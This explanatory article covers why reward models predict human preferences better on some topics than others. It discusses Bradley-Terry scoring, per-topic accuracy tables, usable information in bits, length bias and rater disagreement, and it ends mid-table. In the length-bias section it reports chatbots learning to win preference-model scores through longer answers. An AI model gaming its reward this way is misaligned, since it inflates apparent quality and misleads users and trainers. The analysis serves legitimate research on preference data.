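# Why human preferences are harder to predict on some topics than on others

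## What preference models predict and how accuracy varies by topic

A preference model, also called a reward model, is a machine-learning model that reads a question and an answer and returns a score, which should be higher for answers people would prefer. Chatbot companies need these models because human judgement is slow and expensive, and training a chatbot takes far more judgements than people can supply. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the chatbot writes answers, the preference model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. In "best-of-N" sampling, the chatbot writes several answers to one question and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Mathematics and programming rely less on preference models because a program can often check the answer. General conversation has no such check and still needs learned scores,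 as *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) points out.

How well a preference model's scores match human choices depends heavily on the topic. One model from 2023 picked the answer that Reddit users had voted higher in about four out of five pairs on legal advice, and in two out of three on baking. Random guessing would be right half the time. Newer, much larger models show similar gaps between other topics. Several explanations have been proposed, and they differ on whether models could ever predict preferences as accurately on the hard topics as on the easy ones.

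### Pairs, scores and accuracy

Preference data consists of preference pairs, each with one question, two answers and a label for the winner. In one pair from a Reddit cooking forum, someone with ten pounds of raspberries asks how to separate them into individual seeds. One reply suggests an enzyme that breaks down cellulose. The other says that raspberry stains on a dress fade within weeks. The label records which reply readers voted higher.

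Most preference models turn scores into predictions with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. Write $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the scores of two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to the question $x$. The probability that people prefer the first is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

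The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. Adding ten to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score is meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same question.

Training looks for scores that make the recorded labels probable. For each pair the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

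$$\log\left(1+e^{\,r_{\text{rejected}}-r_{\text{chosen}}}\right)$$

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the loss in this form. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the labelled winner leads by two points, and 2.13 when it trails by two, so the penalty is largest for confident mistakes. If people disagree, with seven in ten choosing the first answer and three the second, the average loss is lowest when the model gives the first answer a 70% chance of being preferred, which corresponds to a score lead of about 0.85. A well-fitted score difference therefore reflects how large the majority is as well as which answer it prefers.

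Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out pairs (pairs the model did not see in training) on which the model gives the labelled winner the higher score. It ignores how far apart the two scores are, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of five.

Accuracy is a proportion, so an accuracy of $p$ on $n$ independent pairs has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. At 70% accuracy, the standard error is 1.4 percentage points on 1,000 pairs and 4.6 on 100. The standard error of the gap between two topics is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. Chance alone often produces a gap of one standard error but rarely a gap of three.

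### Three kinds of label

An accuracy figure also depends on where the labels came from. Forum votes are the easiest to collect because thousands of readers have already voted on comments, and a researcher only has to gather the totals. Each label combines the votes of many readers, but it may be that none of them compared the two comments side by side.

A second source is the individual rater, usually paid, who reads both answers and picks one. NVIDIA built its *HelpSteer3* dataset this way with the annotation firms Scale AI and Translated. Visitors to chatbot-comparison websites do much the same work unpaid.

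The third kind needs no preference, because the researchers start with one answer they know is right and one they know is wrong. *RM-Bench*, a benchmark for preference models, uses this method. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), it has 1,327 questions. Unit tests determine the right answer for 228 coding questions, and known solutions determine it for 529 mathematics questions. For 129 chat questions, the benchmark's builders created the wrong answer by adding factual errors to a good answer from the chatbot GPT-4o. The remaining 441 questions concern safety. The right answer is a refusal if the request is harmful and a helpful reply if it only sounds harmful, as in a question about killing an enemy in a video game.

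A preference model can do well on pairs of correct and incorrect answers by detecting errors, even if it doesn't predict anyone's taste. Averaged over topics, though, predicting human preferences and identifying correct answers can be about equally hard. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, internlm2-7b-reward, a seven-billion-parameter preference model, scored 62.1 on the human-preference half of the PPE benchmark and 60.4 on the correctness half.

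### The Stanford Human Preferences dataset

The most detailed public breakdown by subject comes from forum votes. Kawin Ethayarajh, Heidi Zhang, Yizhong Wang and Dan Jurafsky built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) from 18 Reddit communities, including ones on cooking, law, physics, philosophy and veterinary questions. It contains 385,563 pairs of human-written responses.

Raw vote totals are a poor guide to quality, because a comment posted early has more time to collect votes regardless of merit. To deal with this, the Stanford group used timestamps and kept only pairs in which the later comment scored higher. Suppose one comment appears at nine in the morning and ends with a score of 40, and another appears at noon and ends with 60. The pair enters the dataset with the later comment as the winner, because it scored higher despite less exposure. If the nine o'clock comment had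 finished ahead, the pair would be left out, because the lead might reflect only the head start. This rule discards a lot of data, including all the cases where the early comment really was better. It also doesn't remove the distortion caused by voters seeing the running score.

SHP also required each comment to have a score (one plus its upvotes minus its downvotes) of at least 2, on a post with a score of at least 10. The group dropped edited posts and comments by moderators or by the person who asked. It chose communities where answers "had to be rooted in some objectivity", which included a science forum and excluded forums about personal experience. The differences in accuracy between topics in SHP are therefore differences among fairly factual subjects, and accuracy might well be lower on topics of pure taste. The group also warns that the comment preferred as more helpful is not necessarily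 the more factual one.

Stanford NLP, which created the dataset, trained two preference models on these pairs and on Anthropic's helpfulness data. *SteamSHP-Large* has 780 million parameters, and *SteamSHP-XL*, first uploaded in February 2023, has three billion. Both are small by present standards. They depart slightly from the Bradley–Terry recipe by reading the two answers together and outputting "A" or "B". Scoring each answer separately lowers the smaller model's accuracy by only half a percentage point. The group trained only on Reddit pairs in which the preferred answer had at least twice the other's score, and used at most five pairs per post.

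| Community | Test pairs | SteamSHP-Large | Standard error (points) | SteamSHP-XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social science | 188 | 82.3% | 2.8 | 73.1% |
| Legal advice | 1,011 | 79.6% | 1.3 | 80.7% |
| Anthropology | 268 | 79.3% | 2.5 | 75.9% |
| Physics | 587 | 78.9% | 1.7 | 80.0% |
| Veterinary | 224 | 77.0% | 2.8 | 77.4% |
| Human resources | 395 | 75.1% | 2.2 | 77.4% |
| History | 164 | 74.8% | 3.4 | 74.8% |
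| Academia | 1,708 | 74.4% | 1.1 | 74.4% |
| Simple explanations | 1,070 | 73.1% | 1.4 | 73.9% |
| Cars | 117 | 73.0% | 4.1 | 75.7% |
| Science fiction | 1,987 | 72.7% | 1.0 | 72.8% |
| Cooking | 2,563 | 72.0% | 0.9 | 72.0% |
| Engineering | 2,638 | 71.5% | 0.9 | 71.8% |
| Debate (Change My View) | 1,836 | 69.8% | 1.1 | 70.4% |
| General science | 977 | 69.3% | 1.5 | 71.1% |
| Medical | 455 | 69.2% | 2.2 | 72.1% |
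| Philosophy | 677 | 68.4% | 1.8 | 69.1% |
| Baking | 1,544 | 66.6% | 1.2 | 67.4% |

The standard errors are for the smaller model. They assume that every test pair was scored and that the pairs are independent, and neither assumption quite holds. Stanford NLP scored 18,621 of the 20,753 test pairs, which include Anthropic's, because some were too long for the model to read.

The accuracies for baking and legal advice differ by 13.0 points, with a standard error of 1.75, so the gap is about seven standard errors. Allowing for the unscored pairs hardly changes this. Dependence between pairs matters more. A post with many comments supplies many pairs, and one strong comment can be the preferred comment in several of them, so the model can get them all right or all wrong together. This makes the real standard error larger than the formula gives. But for the gap to shrink to two standard errors,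 the effective number of pairs would have to be about a fourteenth of the nominal number. That seems unlikely, though a handful of posts with many comments could make up a good part of a topic's test set. The usual remedy is a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole posts with replacement and recomputes the accuracy many times to get an interval for it. Stanford NLP reports the accuracies without such intervals.

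Some of the clearer gaps in accuracy are between closely related topics. Accuracy is 9.6 points higher on physics than on general science, a gap of 4.3 standard errors on the same assumptions. It is 5.4 points higher on cooking than on baking, or about 3.6 standard errors. Both gaps are hard to explain by sorting subjects into hard and soft sciences, or into matters of fact and matters of taste.

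Accuracy figures are unreliable for topics with few test pairs. Social science ranks first with the smaller model, at 82.3%, but falls to the middle of the table with the larger model, at 73.1%, although the larger model is more accurate overall. The two percentages fit 107 and 95 correct answers out of 130, so about 130 of the topic's 188 pairs were short enough to score, and the drop reflects a net change of only twelve pairs. The results for the anthropology, history and car forums deserve the same suspicion. The order is much steadier among topics with more than 500 test pairs, with legal advice and physics first under both models and philosophy and baking last. However, the two models share their training and test data, so this agreement could still reflect a quirk in the sample of posts. The cooking, academia and history figures match to four decimal places across the two models, which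 is odd for cooking, with more than 2,500 test pairs, and may be a copying error.

### Gaps in newer models

Such gaps might close as models grow. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested two recent preference models against votes from Arena, a website where visitors pick the better of two chatbots' answers. Arena's own model builds on a 32-billion-parameter language model, and its developers trained it with a Bradley–Terry objective on more than five million human preference pairs. The other model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, is smaller and public. The test left out pairs that voters called ties.

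| Topic | Pairs | Arena's model | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% (±3.0) | 70.8% (±4.2) |
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% (±3.1) | 57.3% (±3.5) |
| Other expert knowledge | 200 | 71.5% (±3.2) | 65.5% (±3.4) |
| Everyday questions | 376 | 74.2% (±2.3) | 59.6% (±2.5) |

The figures in brackets are one standard error, calculated as before. Arena's strong model is 13.6 points more accurate on mathematics than on coding, a gap of about three standard errors, and the weak public model is 13.5 points more accurate. Arena's model is about 17 points more accurate than the public one on both topics. The order of the other topics depends on the model. Arena's model has accuracies within three points of one another on coding, expert knowledge and everyday questions, too close to separate on samples this size, while the public model does better on expert knowledge than on the other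 two. It is surprising that Arena's model predicts votes on coding no better than votes on everyday questions, since a computer can run code and a voter can try it.

Accuracy varies less between topics in the humanities and daily life. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) covers three broad areas with labels that reflect the preferences of particular users, which makes the task harder for a model that knows nothing about the user. The best model tested, Google's Gemini-3-Flash, scored below 76% in all three. Larger models were not reliably more accurate, but six smaller preference models from the Skywork and InternLM families all did worst on art and entertainment. Skywork's eight-billion-parameter model, for instance, scored 66.6% there, 67.0% on lifestyle and personal development, and 71.9% on society and culture.

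RewardBench 2 uses constructed labels and divides its questions by skill more than by subject. The model chooses among four answers, and in most domains only one is right, so guessing scores 25%. The three models below were among the leaders in 2025. Skywork's model was trained to score answers, and the other two are general chatbots used as judges.

| Domain | Questions | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4 |
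|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on topic | 495 | 98.4 | 80.5 | 86.2 |
| Safety | 450 | 96.7 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| Factuality | 475 | 84.6 | 75.5 | 82.7 |
| Several right answers ("ties") | 102 | 81.2 | 81.1 | 83.7 |
| Mathematics | 183 | 77.6 | 89.8 | 74.9 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | 66.3 | 61.9 | 41.9 |

These numbers can't be compared directly with pairwise accuracy. If a model's three comparisons with wrong answers were independent, picking the right answer out of four 66.3% of the time would correspond to preferring it over a single wrong answer about 87% of the time. The ties domain has a separate scoring rule that also counts the margin between right and wrong answers. The differences within the table are still large, and the Stanford AIMS Lab lists the benchmark as not saturated.

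All three models score lowest on precise instructions, as does every other leading model that Malik and colleagues list. A typical item asks for an answer without the letter "u". A few lines of code can check this exactly, but a preference model has to judge it from reading the text. Mathematics is Gemini's best domain and Skywork's second worst, so part of a topic's apparent difficulty depends on the model. When Malik and colleagues trained their own preference models, the choice of underlying language model mattered most in mathematics. There, preference models built on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model beat others ten times the size.

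Five explanations could explain why accuracy varies by topic. People may disagree more about some topics than others, in which case the labels vary and no predictor could match them all. Preferences may be easier to learn where a proof, a program or a known solution can show that an answer is right. People in fields such as baking and philosophy may share standards of quality that they apply consistently but cannot put into words, so a model has no explicit standards to learn from. Voters on some topics may lack the expertise to recognise the better answer and instead choose based on something else, such as confidence or wit. Finally, the hard topics may only lack good training data, in which case more and cleaner pairs would make preferences on them as predictable as on other topics.

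## Usable information: how much a given model can learn from the text

A preference model may do badly on a topic because the answers contain few clues to the label, or because they contain plenty that the model can't use. Pairwise accuracy doesn't distinguish the two cases. Usable information measures, in bits, how much a particular kind of model can learn about the label from the text. Unlike accuracy, it takes the model's confidence into account. Researchers can compute it for the whole text or for a single feature, such as length.

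### Shannon information and its unlimited reader

Claude Shannon's information theory measures uncertainty as entropy. A label that is equally likely to be "A" or "B" has an entropy of one bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The mutual information between a text $X$ and a label $Y$ is the amount by which knowing the text reduces the label's entropy:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Mutual information measures how predictable a topic is for a reader with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computation could decrypt them, but an ordinary reader can learn nothing from them. Similarly, if someone encrypted every answer in SHP, the Reddit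 dataset, with a public-key cipher such as RSA, the mutual information between answers and votes would stay the same, but any real preference model's accuracy would drop to about 50%.

Decrypting the answers would make the votes predictable again but would add no information about them by Shannon's measure, because no computation on a text can increase its mutual information with a label. This theorem is called the data processing inequality.

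Xu and colleagues replace the unlimited reader with a chosen family of models, $\mathcal{V}$. Each model $f$ in the family takes a text, or an empty input $\varnothing$, and returns a probability for every label. The family's uncertainty is the lowest average log loss that any of its members can reach, first without the text and then with it:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](Y)\right], \qquad H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\right]$$

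Usable information, written $I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y)$, is the family's uncertainty without the text minus its uncertainty with the text.

The definition has one technical condition, called "optional ignorance." If a model in the family can make a prediction after reading some text, the family must also include a model that makes the same prediction while ignoring the text. Neural networks meet this condition if training can change all their parameters. The condition ensures that usable information is never negative, because a model that ignores the text is always available. If the family contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. For smaller families, decrypting the text can increase usable information, as can any other processing that puts the text in a form the models handle better.

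The loss used to train a preference model provides most of what is needed to calculate usable information. The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative log-probability of the labelled winner in nats, and dividing it by 0.693 converts it to bits. If "A" and "B" win equally often, a model given no text has an average loss of at least one bit per pair. Usable information is then one bit minus the preference model's average loss in bits on held-out pairs.

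### Converting accuracy into bits

Take a model that gives its favoured answer the same probability $p$ in every pair and is right in exactly that share of pairs, so that its confidence is calibrated. With balanced labels, its usable information is

$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

At 80% accuracy, usable information comes to about 0.28 bits, and at 67% to about 0.085. These accuracies are close to those of the smaller SteamSHP model on legal advice and baking, respectively. Although they differ by 13 points, by this measure the model gets less than a third as much usable information from the baking forum as from the legal advice forum. Both amounts are far below the full bit needed to determine every label.

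Real models are more confident about some pairs than others, which raises the amount of usable information. A model that is certain and right on 60% of pairs and gives even odds on the rest would also be 80% accurate, but it would have 0.60 bits. A calibrated model with 80% accuracy can have anything from 0.28 to 0.60 bits, and one with 67% accuracy anything from 0.085 to 0.34. The ranges overlap, so a topic with lower accuracy can contain more usable information, for instance if some of its pairs are easy to predict and the rest are nearly unpredictable.

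### Scoring a single pair

Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, extended the measure to single examples. Their pointwise usable information for a text $x$ with label $y$ is

$$\mathrm{PVI}(x \to y) = -\log_2 g[\varnothing](y) + \log_2 g'[x](y)$$

where $g'$ is the best model in the family at predicting labels from texts, and $g$ is the best at predicting them from nothing. Nobody can find the best model exactly, so in practice the estimate takes four steps:

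1. Fine-tune a pretrained model on the training pairs, with the question and both answers as input and the label as output. This gives $g'$.
2. Fine-tune a second copy on the same labels with an empty string as the input. This gives $g$, which learns only how common each label is.
3. For each held-out pair, look up the probability that each model gives to the recorded label, and take the difference of the logarithms.
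4. Average the differences over all held-out pairs to estimate the usable information of the dataset.

Suppose readers preferred the reply about the enzyme in the cooking pair on separating raspberries into seeds. The model without text gives that label a probability of 50%. If the model with text gives it 90%, the pointwise value is $1 + \log_2 0.9$, or 0.85 bits. With balanced labels, the value for a pair can't exceed one bit, but it has no lower limit.

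A negative value means the model would have done better on that pair by ignoring the text. *Data Checklist* (Zhang, Behzad and colleagues, 2024) lists several such pairs from the harmlessness part of Anthropic's preference data, where paid raters chose between a chatbot's replies. In one, a user asks for tips on stealing from the cash register at work. The first reply promises a comprehensive guide to the theft, and the second asks whether the user is trying to get caught and fired. The recorded winner is the first reply, and the pair's value is −1.92 bits. With balanced labels, this would mean the model gave the recorded winner a probability of about 13%. Here the model is right and the label looks like a mistake. Of the eight pairs with the lowest values in this dataset, Zhang and colleagues judged three to be mislabeled and three to be ambiguous.

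Fine-tuning two copies of a large model takes a lot of compute. In *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead prompted a single model twice, once with a few worked examples and their labels and once with only the labels. The resulting estimates were noisy in small models and more reliable in larger ones.

A later paper, *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025), ranks preference pairs by the score difference between the chosen and rejected answers, computed from a chatbot that had already been through preference training. It applies this method to SHP, among other datasets. For a Bradley–Terry model with balanced labels, the pointwise value is one plus the logarithm of the predicted probability, which always rises with the score difference, so the two measures would put the pairs in the same order if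 computed from the same model. But the 2025 method takes its scores from an existing model instead of fitting one to the dataset being ranked, so it doesn't estimate how much a model could learn from that dataset.

### Bits in preference datasets

Usable information can also show which part of a text a model relies on. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that tweets in a hate speech dataset held 0.724 bits about their labels for BERT, a small language model from Google, and that 50 potentially offensive words held 0.490 bits without the rest of the text. A conditional version, due to John Hewitt and colleagues, asks how much the text adds for a model that already knows some feature $\Phi$ of it:

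$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y \mid \Phi(X)) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \Phi(X)) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \Phi(X) \cup \{X\})$$

To estimate the last term, researchers append the feature to the text and fine-tune on both together.

*Data Checklist* uses five of these quantities to define ten tests for a dataset: the information in the whole text, in the feature alone, in the text with the feature removed, in the text beyond the feature, and in the text beyond its feature-free version. Each quantity gives two tests, one that passes above 0.01 bits and one that passes below. For example, a feature is "applicable" if it carries more than 0.01 bits by itself, and "sufficient" if the text adds less than 0.01 bits to it. Three of the paper's four authors, Heidi Zhang, Kawin Ethayarajh and Dan Jurafsky, had also helped to build SHP.

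Zhang and colleagues used T5-base, a small language model from Google, to measure how much the difference in word count between two answers helps predict which one people preferred.

| Input | SHP (Reddit votes) | Anthropic helpfulness (paid raters) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 0.117 bits | – |
| Length difference alone | 0.066 | 0.037 |
| Whole text, beyond length difference | 0.069 | 0.079 |
| Text with lengths equalised | 0.031 | – |
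| Whole text, beyond equalised text | 0.073 | – |

The 0.117 bits for SHP match a calibrated model with constant confidence that is right 70% of the time. Length difference alone provides 0.066 bits, more than half of that amount, which corresponds to 65% accuracy. A model that only counts words would thus achieve most of the improvement over guessing that a model using the full text achieves. Length difference provides a little over half as much information in Anthropic's data as in SHP, perhaps because Anthropic's paid raters compared two replies from a chatbot, while Reddit users voted on comments that people wrote at very different lengths.

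The figures for equalised text are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues removed length differences by repeating the shorter answer until it was as long as the other. The repetition can reveal which answer was shorter, but it may also make the text harder for the model to use, so the estimate of 0.031 bits of usable information from the content could be too high or too low.

The table also shows some error in the method. In SHP, the last two rows add up to 0.104 bits, which is the total for a model given both the original and the equalised text. In theory, the extra input can't leave the model worse off than the original text alone, which gives 0.117 bits. The shortfall of 0.013 bits must therefore come from imperfect training or sampling, and it is larger than the 0.01-bit threshold that decides whether a test passes. Length difference alone plus the text beyond it comes to 0.135 bits,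 more than the text gives by itself. This excess could be a real effect, since a model that counts poorly may benefit from being given the counts, just as it would benefit from decryption.

The same study found 0.0247 bits in UltraFeedback, a dataset of chatbot answers labeled using GPT-4's scores. Zhang and colleagues also applied the measure to a second task, in which the model generates the preferred answer and the bits are averaged per token. Figures from the two tasks aren't comparable, so it would be risky to conclude that UltraFeedback's labels are five times less predictable than Reddit votes.

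### Length as a shortcut

If a preference model predicts votes mostly by length, its accuracy on a topic may depend on how often longer answers win there. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied this in three datasets: human judgements of answers to open-ended questions (WebGPT), votes on technical questions from Stack Exchange, and synthetic preferences between conversational replies (RLCD). They trained preference models on the ordinary data and again on data balanced so that longer answers had no overall advantage.

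| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, length-balanced training |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions | 61.5% | 52.6% |
| Technical questions | 70.0% | 61.9% |
| Conversation | 80.0% | 73.1% |

On open-ended questions, the model did little better than guessing. At constant confidence, its usable information would fall from about 0.04 bits to 0.002. The model lost almost as many points on technical questions, but the balanced model still did as well there as the ordinary model did on open-ended questions.

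Chatbots trained against these preference models also learned to rely on length. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length from before and after reinforcement learning, 2% of the gain in score remained for open-ended questions, 27% for conversation and 53% for technical questions. They suggest that technical answers may depend more on features other than length, but also that the technical chatbot's answers were already close to the maximum length and had little room to grow. In another experiment, they dropped the preference model and rewarded answers only for approaching a target length. Language models acting as judges preferred the resulting chatbot to the original in 56% of comparisons on open-ended questions, against 58% for a chatbot trained with the preference model. These judges may themselves have favoured longer answers.

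*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that people have a consistent but modest tendency to choose longer answers, too weak for length alone to separate chosen answers from rejected ones. Length can also be a sign of quality, because people often want detail and detailed answers tend to be longer (*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, 2025). *One Bias After Another* (2026) likewise argues against treating this link as coincidence and cites work that splits it into how desirable an answer is and how much information it contains.

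Attempts to remove the length effect have had side effects that fit this view. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes two methods that weakened the link between length and score. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on questions where raters wanted the longer answer. A preference model that loses accuracy after such a correction may have lost real information about what people want along with the shortcut. Some experiments on larger models control for style, including length, so their results need the same caution.

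Zhang and colleagues tried a simpler correction on SHP, removing every training pair in which one answer was more than twice as long as the other. This cut 199,000 pairs to 110,000. A chatbot trained directly on the remaining pairs wrote answers averaging 57 words instead of 109, while its accuracy at ranking held-out pairs fell by only 0.11 points. The small drop is surprising because length supplies a large share of the usable information. The model may have learned to use the smaller differences in length that remained, or to use content when length was less helpful.

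Content predicts preferences even after researchers control for length. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) removed questions with objectively correct answers from seven preference datasets and looked for features that people can describe in words. On Reddit, comments that offered anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance won about 10 percentage points more often than others of the same length. Across the datasets, a simple model using such features had an AUC of 0.672, and a fine-tuned preference model had an AUC of 0.766. AUC measures ranking quality, and guessing scores 0.5.

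### Comparing topics

The amount of usable information, measured in bits, depends on the family of models as well as the topic. In the test by Li and colleagues on votes from Arena, Arena's own preference model was 73.9% accurate on coding and the smaller public model was 57.3% accurate. If each model's confidence were constant across pairs, these accuracies would correspond to 0.17 and 0.015 bits, an elevenfold difference on the same pairs. The two models also had different training data, so the difference isn't due to the family alone. Most published figures for preference datasets come from T5-base and may be a poor guide to how much a current model could learn from the text.

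Estimates also depend on the amount of data. Xu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the error is below a bound that grows with the complexity of the model family and usually shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. Modern language models are very complex families, and Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) point out in *Mecha-nudges for Machines* that fine-tuning is not guaranteed to find the best model in the family. A practical check is to train on increasing amounts of data and see whether the estimate levels off. For BERT on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, Ethayarajh and colleagues got the same estimate from 80% of the training data as from all of it. Preferences on a small forum might look harder to predict than those on a large one simply because the small forum has too few pairs for the estimate to level off.

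The model's probabilities need to be right as well as its rankings. Suppose a model is 80% accurate on balanced pairs but always 99% confident. Its average loss is 1.34 bits, so the estimate of usable information is −0.34 bits, although the true quantity can't be negative. Overtraining pushes models toward overconfidence. On SNLI, Ethayarajh and colleagues saw the estimates fall to their lowest after ten passes through the training data, when accuracy had barely declined. Dividing all scores by a constant fitted on separate data can correct much of the overconfidence without changing any rankings. A comparison of topics would need such a correction for each topic.

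Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that if researchers train one model on all topics and then average the pointwise values within one topic, the average isn't that topic's usable information, because the model was fitted to the whole mixture. Imagine two forums of equal size where the only clue to which answer people prefer is which one uses rarer words. The answer with rarer words wins 80% of the time in the first forum and 40% in the second. A model that can't tell the forums apart learns that this answer wins 60% of the time.

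| | Average under the shared model | Usable information with a model of its own |
|---|---|---|
| First forum (rarer words win 80%) | 0.15 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Second forum (rarer words win 40%) | −0.09 | 0.03 |

The shared model understates both forums and gives the second a negative estimate. *Data Checklist* reports similar results. Across all of SHP, word rarity supplied 0.006 bits, too little to pass the test. Among six communities, the figures ranged from −0.086 to 0.029, and the science and car forums passed. Rare words may well signal expertise there. But SHP has only 117 test pairs from the car forum, so an estimate near 0.03 bits has a standard error of roughly 0.03.

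Fitting a separate model to each group avoids the problem of training on a mixture. Frey and Ethayarajh did this with six million product listings on the shopping site Etsy, to compare how much the text revealed about an AI agent's choices before and after the release of ChatGPT. For each period, they trained one model with the text and one without it. The same design would work for the 18 communities in SHP, with equal numbers of training pairs so that large forums had no advantage. However, a model for the baking forum could no longer learn from the cooking forum, which is a loss if the question is how well one preference model could do on all the communities.

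Even a perfect estimate for one model family would not show why a value is low. Suppose that on one topic every pair splits readers 70 to 30, the majority's favourite is "A" as often as "B", and each label records one reader's choice. A model that always identifies the favourite and gives it a probability of 70% has 0.12 bits of usable information. No model could have more, because the readers' disagreement limits accuracy to 70%. On another topic all readers agree, but the model misses most of what they notice and is right 70% of the time. It also has 0.12 bits, but a better model could reach a full bit.

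Pointwise values tend to be lower where people disagree. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that average values rose with the share of annotators who supported the recorded label. The link is weak for individual examples. Lu and colleagues found correlations of 0.32 and 0.34 in the two datasets they checked, so agreement accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in pointwise values. Both datasets concern logical relations between sentences, and the link could be stronger or weaker for preferences.

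Removing low-value pairs is a rough test of whether they are noise. Zhang and colleagues dropped all pairs with negative values from Anthropic's harmlessness data, about 18% of the total, and used the rest to train a chatbot based on Mistral-7B, a much larger model than T5-base. The chatbot gave the labelled winner the higher probability in 64.6% of held-out pairs, compared with 60.4% after training on everything and 60.7% after dropping the same number at random. Many of the dropped pairs evidently misled the larger model too, as wrong labels would. On UltraFeedback, the same filter removed almost half the pairs and raised this accuracy by only half a percentage point. A pair can also be useful for one model and useless for another, and *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) criticises earlier selection methods for treating quality as a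 property of the data alone.

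## The view that disagreement between raters sets the limit

When readers split 70 to 30 over two answers, no model can correctly predict more than 70% of their individual votes. More data or a larger model won't raise that limit, because nothing in the text indicates which reader will cast the vote. On this view, the hard topics are the ones people disagree about most, and that disagreement causes the low accuracy.

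Disagreement probably varies by topic. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to rate the importance of different qualities in a chatbot from 0 to 100. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89, with standard deviations of 14 to 16 points. Alignment with values averaged 54, with a standard deviation of 26, and people also differed widely about creativity. People are therefore likely to disagree more about poems, which depend on qualities they value differently, than about answers to tax law questions, which depend mostly on qualities nearly everyone wants.

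Model scores also match human ratings less closely where people disagree. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compares the two on 500 pairs of answers. The rank correlation for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct falls from 0.43 on all the pairs to 0.25 on the 300 most disputed. For INF-ORM, a 70-billion-parameter preference model, it falls from 0.25 to 0.11 on the 325 most disputed. Part of this drop may be a statistical artefact, because pairs that people agree on tend to have a clear winner. Removing them narrows the range of human scores, which lowers the correlation even if the model is no worse on the remaining pairs.

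### Agreement among experts, topic by topic

The clearest evidence broken down by subject comes from long research reports that chatbots compile from web searches. Lv, Zhou and colleagues collected 5,651 pairs of such reports for *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026). They recruited 16 experts with at least a master's degree, and three of them judged each pair independently. The majority's choice became the label.

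Two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs. Raw agreement is hard to interpret alone, because two people who toss coins also agree half the time. Kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 0 for raters who answer at random and 1 for raters who always agree. When each answer in a pair is equally likely to win, chance agreement is 50%, so 71.4% agreement gives a kappa of 0.428, the figure Lv and colleagues report. The same conversion gives approximate agreement rates for the topics with the highest and lowest kappas in their study.

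| Topic | Kappa | Approximate raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | 0.503 | 75% |
| Science and technology | 0.476 | 74% |
| All topics | 0.428 | 71% |
| Daily life | 0.371 | 69% |
| Arts | 0.348 | 67% |

This view predicts that order. Lv and colleagues then trained a language model to write a scoring rubric for each question, and a second language model used the rubric to score both reports. The system picked the majority's choice in 65.7% of held-out pairs. GPT-5 did so in 59.9% when asked to compare the reports directly. Lv and colleagues call the 71.4% agreement between experts a "practical upper bound" for any model trained on these labels. They conclude that their system has closed most of the gap and that its remaining errors come largely from ambiguous pairs.

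The agreement rate depends on which pairs raters compare as well as on the topics. Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports for each question, and people agree less often when two answers are close in quality.

### Everyday questions

A second result suggests a similar limit. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, gathered 10,794 votes from Arena, the chatbot-comparison website, on creative and everyday requests that need no technical accuracy. They built a benchmark called DailyBench from the same questions and tested seven public preference models on held-out votes.

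| Preference model | RewardBench 2 | Everyday questions |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 68.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4% | 66.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7% | 66.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 71.8% | 62.1% |
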